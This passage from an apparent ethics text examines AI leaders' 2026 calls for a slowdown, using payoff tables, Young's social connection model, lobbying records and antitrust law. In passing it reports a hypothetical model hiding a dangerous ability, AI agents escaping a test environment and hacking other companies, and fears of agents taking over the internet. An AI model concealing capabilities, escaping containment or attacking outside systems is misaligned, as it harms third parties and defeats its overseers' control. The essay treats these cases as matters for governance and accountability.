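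An employee who learns of a serious danger through their work has a duty to report it, even after resigning. Suppose Tom finds that a model has concealed a dangerous ability, and his managers cut this from his report. He may be one of very few people who know. He should raise it inside the company first and, if nobody acts, tell a regulator or the public, even if he has signed a confidentiality agreement. An employer can fairly ask him to protect its trade secrets, but not to hide a serious danger from the people exposed to it. A 2025 California law gives special protection to employees who report catastrophic dangers if their job is to assess or manage such risks. It would cover Tom but probably not Clara, so it would be fair to expect him to speak sooner than her.

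Coxon's warning was different because it depended on his judgement of the AI race and disclosed no secret. Colleagues who share that judgement can say so while keeping their jobs, as Hubinger and Marks did. A public warning meets part of an employee's responsibility, but an employee who then goes back to training the next model still has to justify that work.

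## AI leaders' calls for a slowdown in 2026: the duty to change the rules one pleads

Jacob Coxon asked AI researchers to "call for different conditions". More than a thousand of them had done so six weeks earlier, and their executives followed in the autumn. Anyone who cites competition as an excuse implies that they would behave better under other rules, so it is fair to ask what they have done to get those rules.

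### From the staff letter to the November proposals

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude already wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

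A week later, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. A copy of the list saved on the first day had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The reported total was more than 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever.

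Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Pachocki then wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

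Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else.

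Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella backed the call within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

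On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary in practice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the job as done.

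On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

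### What the companies kept building

OpenAI launched a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, shortly before Altman raised the idea of a joint pause. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, not for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, of 21 September, called for shared international rules but listed an automated AI researcher as the first of the company's goals. OpenAI presented a range of new products on the day of the White House accord, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Altman did postpone the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

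Anthropic spent the autumn preparing its own stock offering and announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Three weeks later it postponed the training of their successor from November to January at the earliest. Nolan reported that it was also moving more than a hundred people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

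The companies were slowing some work while speeding up other work. Amodei had said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he was not breaking his word by continuing to train models. But he and Altman were both doing something they said was happening too fast, and their defence was that neither could stop alone.

### What the race excuses

Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. The table gives invented values for two companies. Each number is what the outcome is worth to the company making the choice.

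| The company's choice | If the other slows down | If the other keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 0 |
| Keep racing | 10 | 4 |

Both companies would rather both slow down than both race, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does. As in the harder version of the Gulf funding example, trust alone won't help.

If these numbers are right, a company has an excuse for not slowing down alone, but how good it is depends on what the zero measures. Continuing may be justified if the zero means that a careless competitor would take the lead and put everyone in more danger. The excuse is weak if only shareholders would lose money, because a company may not endanger the public to protect its share price.

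On the same numbers, the company has no excuse for opposing a binding rule. A law that makes both companies slow down replaces an outcome worth 4 with one worth 8, so a company with these preferences should want it. A large enough fine would also work. A fine of 5 cuts the value of racing to 5 if the other company slows down and to minus 1 if the other company races, so slowing down is better in both cases. A company that still opposes such a law has to show that the law is badly designed or admit that it never preferred a joint slowdown.

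The company also cannot refuse a conditional offer that it can check. Suppose its competitor promises to slow down for as long as the company does, and to start racing again if inspectors catch it cheating. The company gets 4 if it refuses, because both then race, and 8 if it accepts and complies. If it cheats, it gets 10 if nobody notices and 4 if the inspectors find out. If they catch one cheat in three, cheating is worth 8 on average (two-thirds of 10 plus one-third of 4), the same as complying. At any higher detection rate, complying is the better choice. An honest company would probably want a higher rate, since it gets nothing if the other cheats unnoticed, but the inspectors do not have to be perfect. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators largely for this reason, and called them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

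The table leaves out other competitors. If two American companies slow down while a third or a Chinese company carries on, they may both lose and the public may be no safer. That is a good reason to want a rule that covers more companies, but not to oppose every rule. Amodei pairs his proposals with tighter limits on selling chips to China.

The table also omits partial slowdowns. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November show that a company can slow down somewhat on its own and remain in the race. Ana, the baker, might have an excuse for keeping her smoky oven while the supermarket kept its own, but she would have none for refusing to clean her chimney or, worse, campaigning against a law on filters.

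### Young's factory owner

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young worked out what people owe when they do harm under pressures that many others help create. Her main example was the clothing industry. A factory owner pays his workers very little for long days in an unsafe building. He says the big brands order from wherever costs are lowest, so if he alone raised wages, he would lose the orders and the workers would lose their jobs.

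Young thought we can blame a factory owner for how he treats his workers. But blaming him doesn't explain why the factory down the road is much the same, and replacing him would change little. The brands, their customers and governments that fail to enforce labour laws all add to the pressure on him, mostly by doing things people regard as normal.

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), Young called her answer the social connection model. People whose actions help produce an unjust outcome share a responsibility to work together to change the process behind it. This responsibility concerns what they do next, and a person can have it without being guilty of anything. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. The factory owner could join other owners and the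 unions in asking for an enforced minimum wage, much as Marx's potters asked for a law on children's hours.

In December 2025 an essay in The Conversation applied the model to OpenAI. On this view, the company's leaders deserve less blame for what they do under competition than if they acted freely, but they have a greater duty to help change the terms of that competition because they have more power over them. AI leaders have much more influence than a clothing manufacturer, who can seldom sway the brands he supplies. When Amodei published an essay, the heads of OpenAI and three of the world's largest technology companies answered it the same day.

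Young said that her model adds to ordinary blame and does not replace it. An executive who made billions from the race therefore can't answer every accusation by blaming the system and promising to support reform. A factory owner who locks the fire exits is guilty, whatever the brands pay him. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, those executives are to blame in the ordinary way, whatever part others played in the race.

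Young was more reluctant to blame people for failing to work for reform. She thought they could fairly be criticized, but that accusations of guilt would make them defensive. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She argued that if someone has a duty to act this year and does nothing, by next year she has failed in that duty. Nussbaum seems to be right, because otherwise the duty would always lie in the future and nobody could ever breach it. A leader who pleads competition therefore has a weaker excuse with each year in which he could have tried to change the rules and did not.

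### Proposals that cost their authors something

Calling for reform is easy, so the best evidence that a leader takes this duty seriously is a proposal that would burden his own company. Amodei has a fairly good record by that test. His November plan would require companies to assess the risks of a leading model whenever they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the model and could block its release or even its internal training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

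Mowshowitz quotes two further passages in which Amodei supports rules that would be inconvenient for Anthropic. Amodei wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he thinks companies that obey the new rules should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. The proposals have also hurt him politically. Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman", and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

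Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, while the shortest wait Amodei would impose by law is 60. Anthropic's wait covers only research meant to make later models more capable, so safety staff can use a new model at once. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The incentives in the payoff table excuse a gap of roughly this size, since a company that waited two months alone could fall well behind. They also give a company that keeps to the shorter wait a reason to lobby hard for the longer one.

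Amodei also has a way to change the terms of competition without a law. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The method is clever, but it doesn't require Anthropic to lead the field. Amodei concedes that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz adds that the method may achieve little if even the most careful company's standards are far too low.

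The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that calls for a slowdown can work while the industry polices itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei modelled his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic's evaluators could only report what they saw.

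The November plan partly answers the point about penalties, because it would let testers block a model, but it does not answer the point about the stock offering. Anthropic might have fallen behind without new capital, and trying to keep up would be excusable under the payoff table. However, $81 billion can also speed up the race for every company, and a leader who says he is racing only because others are has a duty not to speed it up himself.

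OpenAI's proposal also has some substance. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman accept limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", though their company was built to pursue superintelligence. With an agreed measure of capability, their idea could become the kind of conditional offer that companies can check. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. His response is reasonable as long as the two companies go on to find a better measure.

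### The leaked bill and the lobbying record

Companies' private lobbying can differ from their leaders' public statements. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

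Six weeks later Amodei was calling for licensed testers, powers to block training and freedom for the states. The criticism may have changed his mind, or the bill may have been a compromise that Anthropic thought Congress might pass, while the essay described what he really wanted. Either way, the leak counts against him, because a company's draft bill is better evidence of what it would settle for than its chief executive's essay. But even the weaker bill would have created some binding rules, so the leak does not show that he opposed them.

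OpenAI's record is worse. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license powerful AI models. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its planned AI law. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the California safety bill that Anthropic had asked legislators to narrow. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Brockman, in a personal capacity, later became one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against candidates who favour strict AI laws.

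Preferring one national law to fifty state laws isn't hypocritical. But Congress was not close to passing a national law in 2024, so defeating the state bill meant having no binding rule at all. States have since passed their own laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the legislators behind three of them, called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".

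Companies have to disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but not which side they take. OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, nearly seven times what it spent in 2023, according to *MIT Technology Review*. That figure doesn't show whether the company was asking for strict rules or trying to stop them, so its letters about particular bills are more informative.

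This evidence suggests that Amodei has done more than Altman to change the rules he cites as an excuse, and started sooner. OpenAI's leaders spent part of 2023 and 2024 resisting the kind of law that would have weakened their excuse. Their recent proposals are a real change, but they do not undo that earlier resistance.

### Is antitrust law a real obstacle?

Companies that want to slow down together say competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

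American courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to train fewer models, or to release them later, resembles a limit on output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might therefore prevent an agreed pause. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may also deter companies from testing models jointly or sharing information about dangers, even when the public would clearly benefit.

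Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. Altman said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. As a smaller remedy, Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce, without a new law, that they will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason.

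Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement between the companies on how fast to go. A public offer to slow down if a competitor does the same also carries some risk, as the lawsuit shows, although the claim may fail. But no company needs its competitors' agreement to admit evaluators or delay its own model. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. Antitrust law may therefore excuse Altman and Amodei for not making a deal with each other, but it cannot excuse either company for opposing a bill that would make the deal unnecessary.

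### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. Anthropic would benefit from some kinds of slowdown. A company in front keeps its lead if everyone has to stop, and it can afford inspectors more easily than a small one can. In September Amodei wrote that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

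His plan only partly fits the charge. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small startup could ignore them, and the thresholds would first stop the most capable models, which may well be Anthropic's. A company trying to capture its regulator would also be unlikely to ask for stricter state laws and continued liability. The October bill fits the charge better, since it combined weak federal powers with limits on the states. Sacks's position invites similar suspicion, because companies that face no binding rules benefit from the claim that a voluntary accord is enough.

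Even if Amodei's motives are mixed, the rule he proposes could still be good. A factory owner who asks for a minimum wage may hope to bankrupt a cheaper competitor, but the workers still need the higher wage. Such a motive is a reason for legislators to let someone else write the details. Legislators may soon have that chance because, as Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The companies will then have to support or oppose actual bills.
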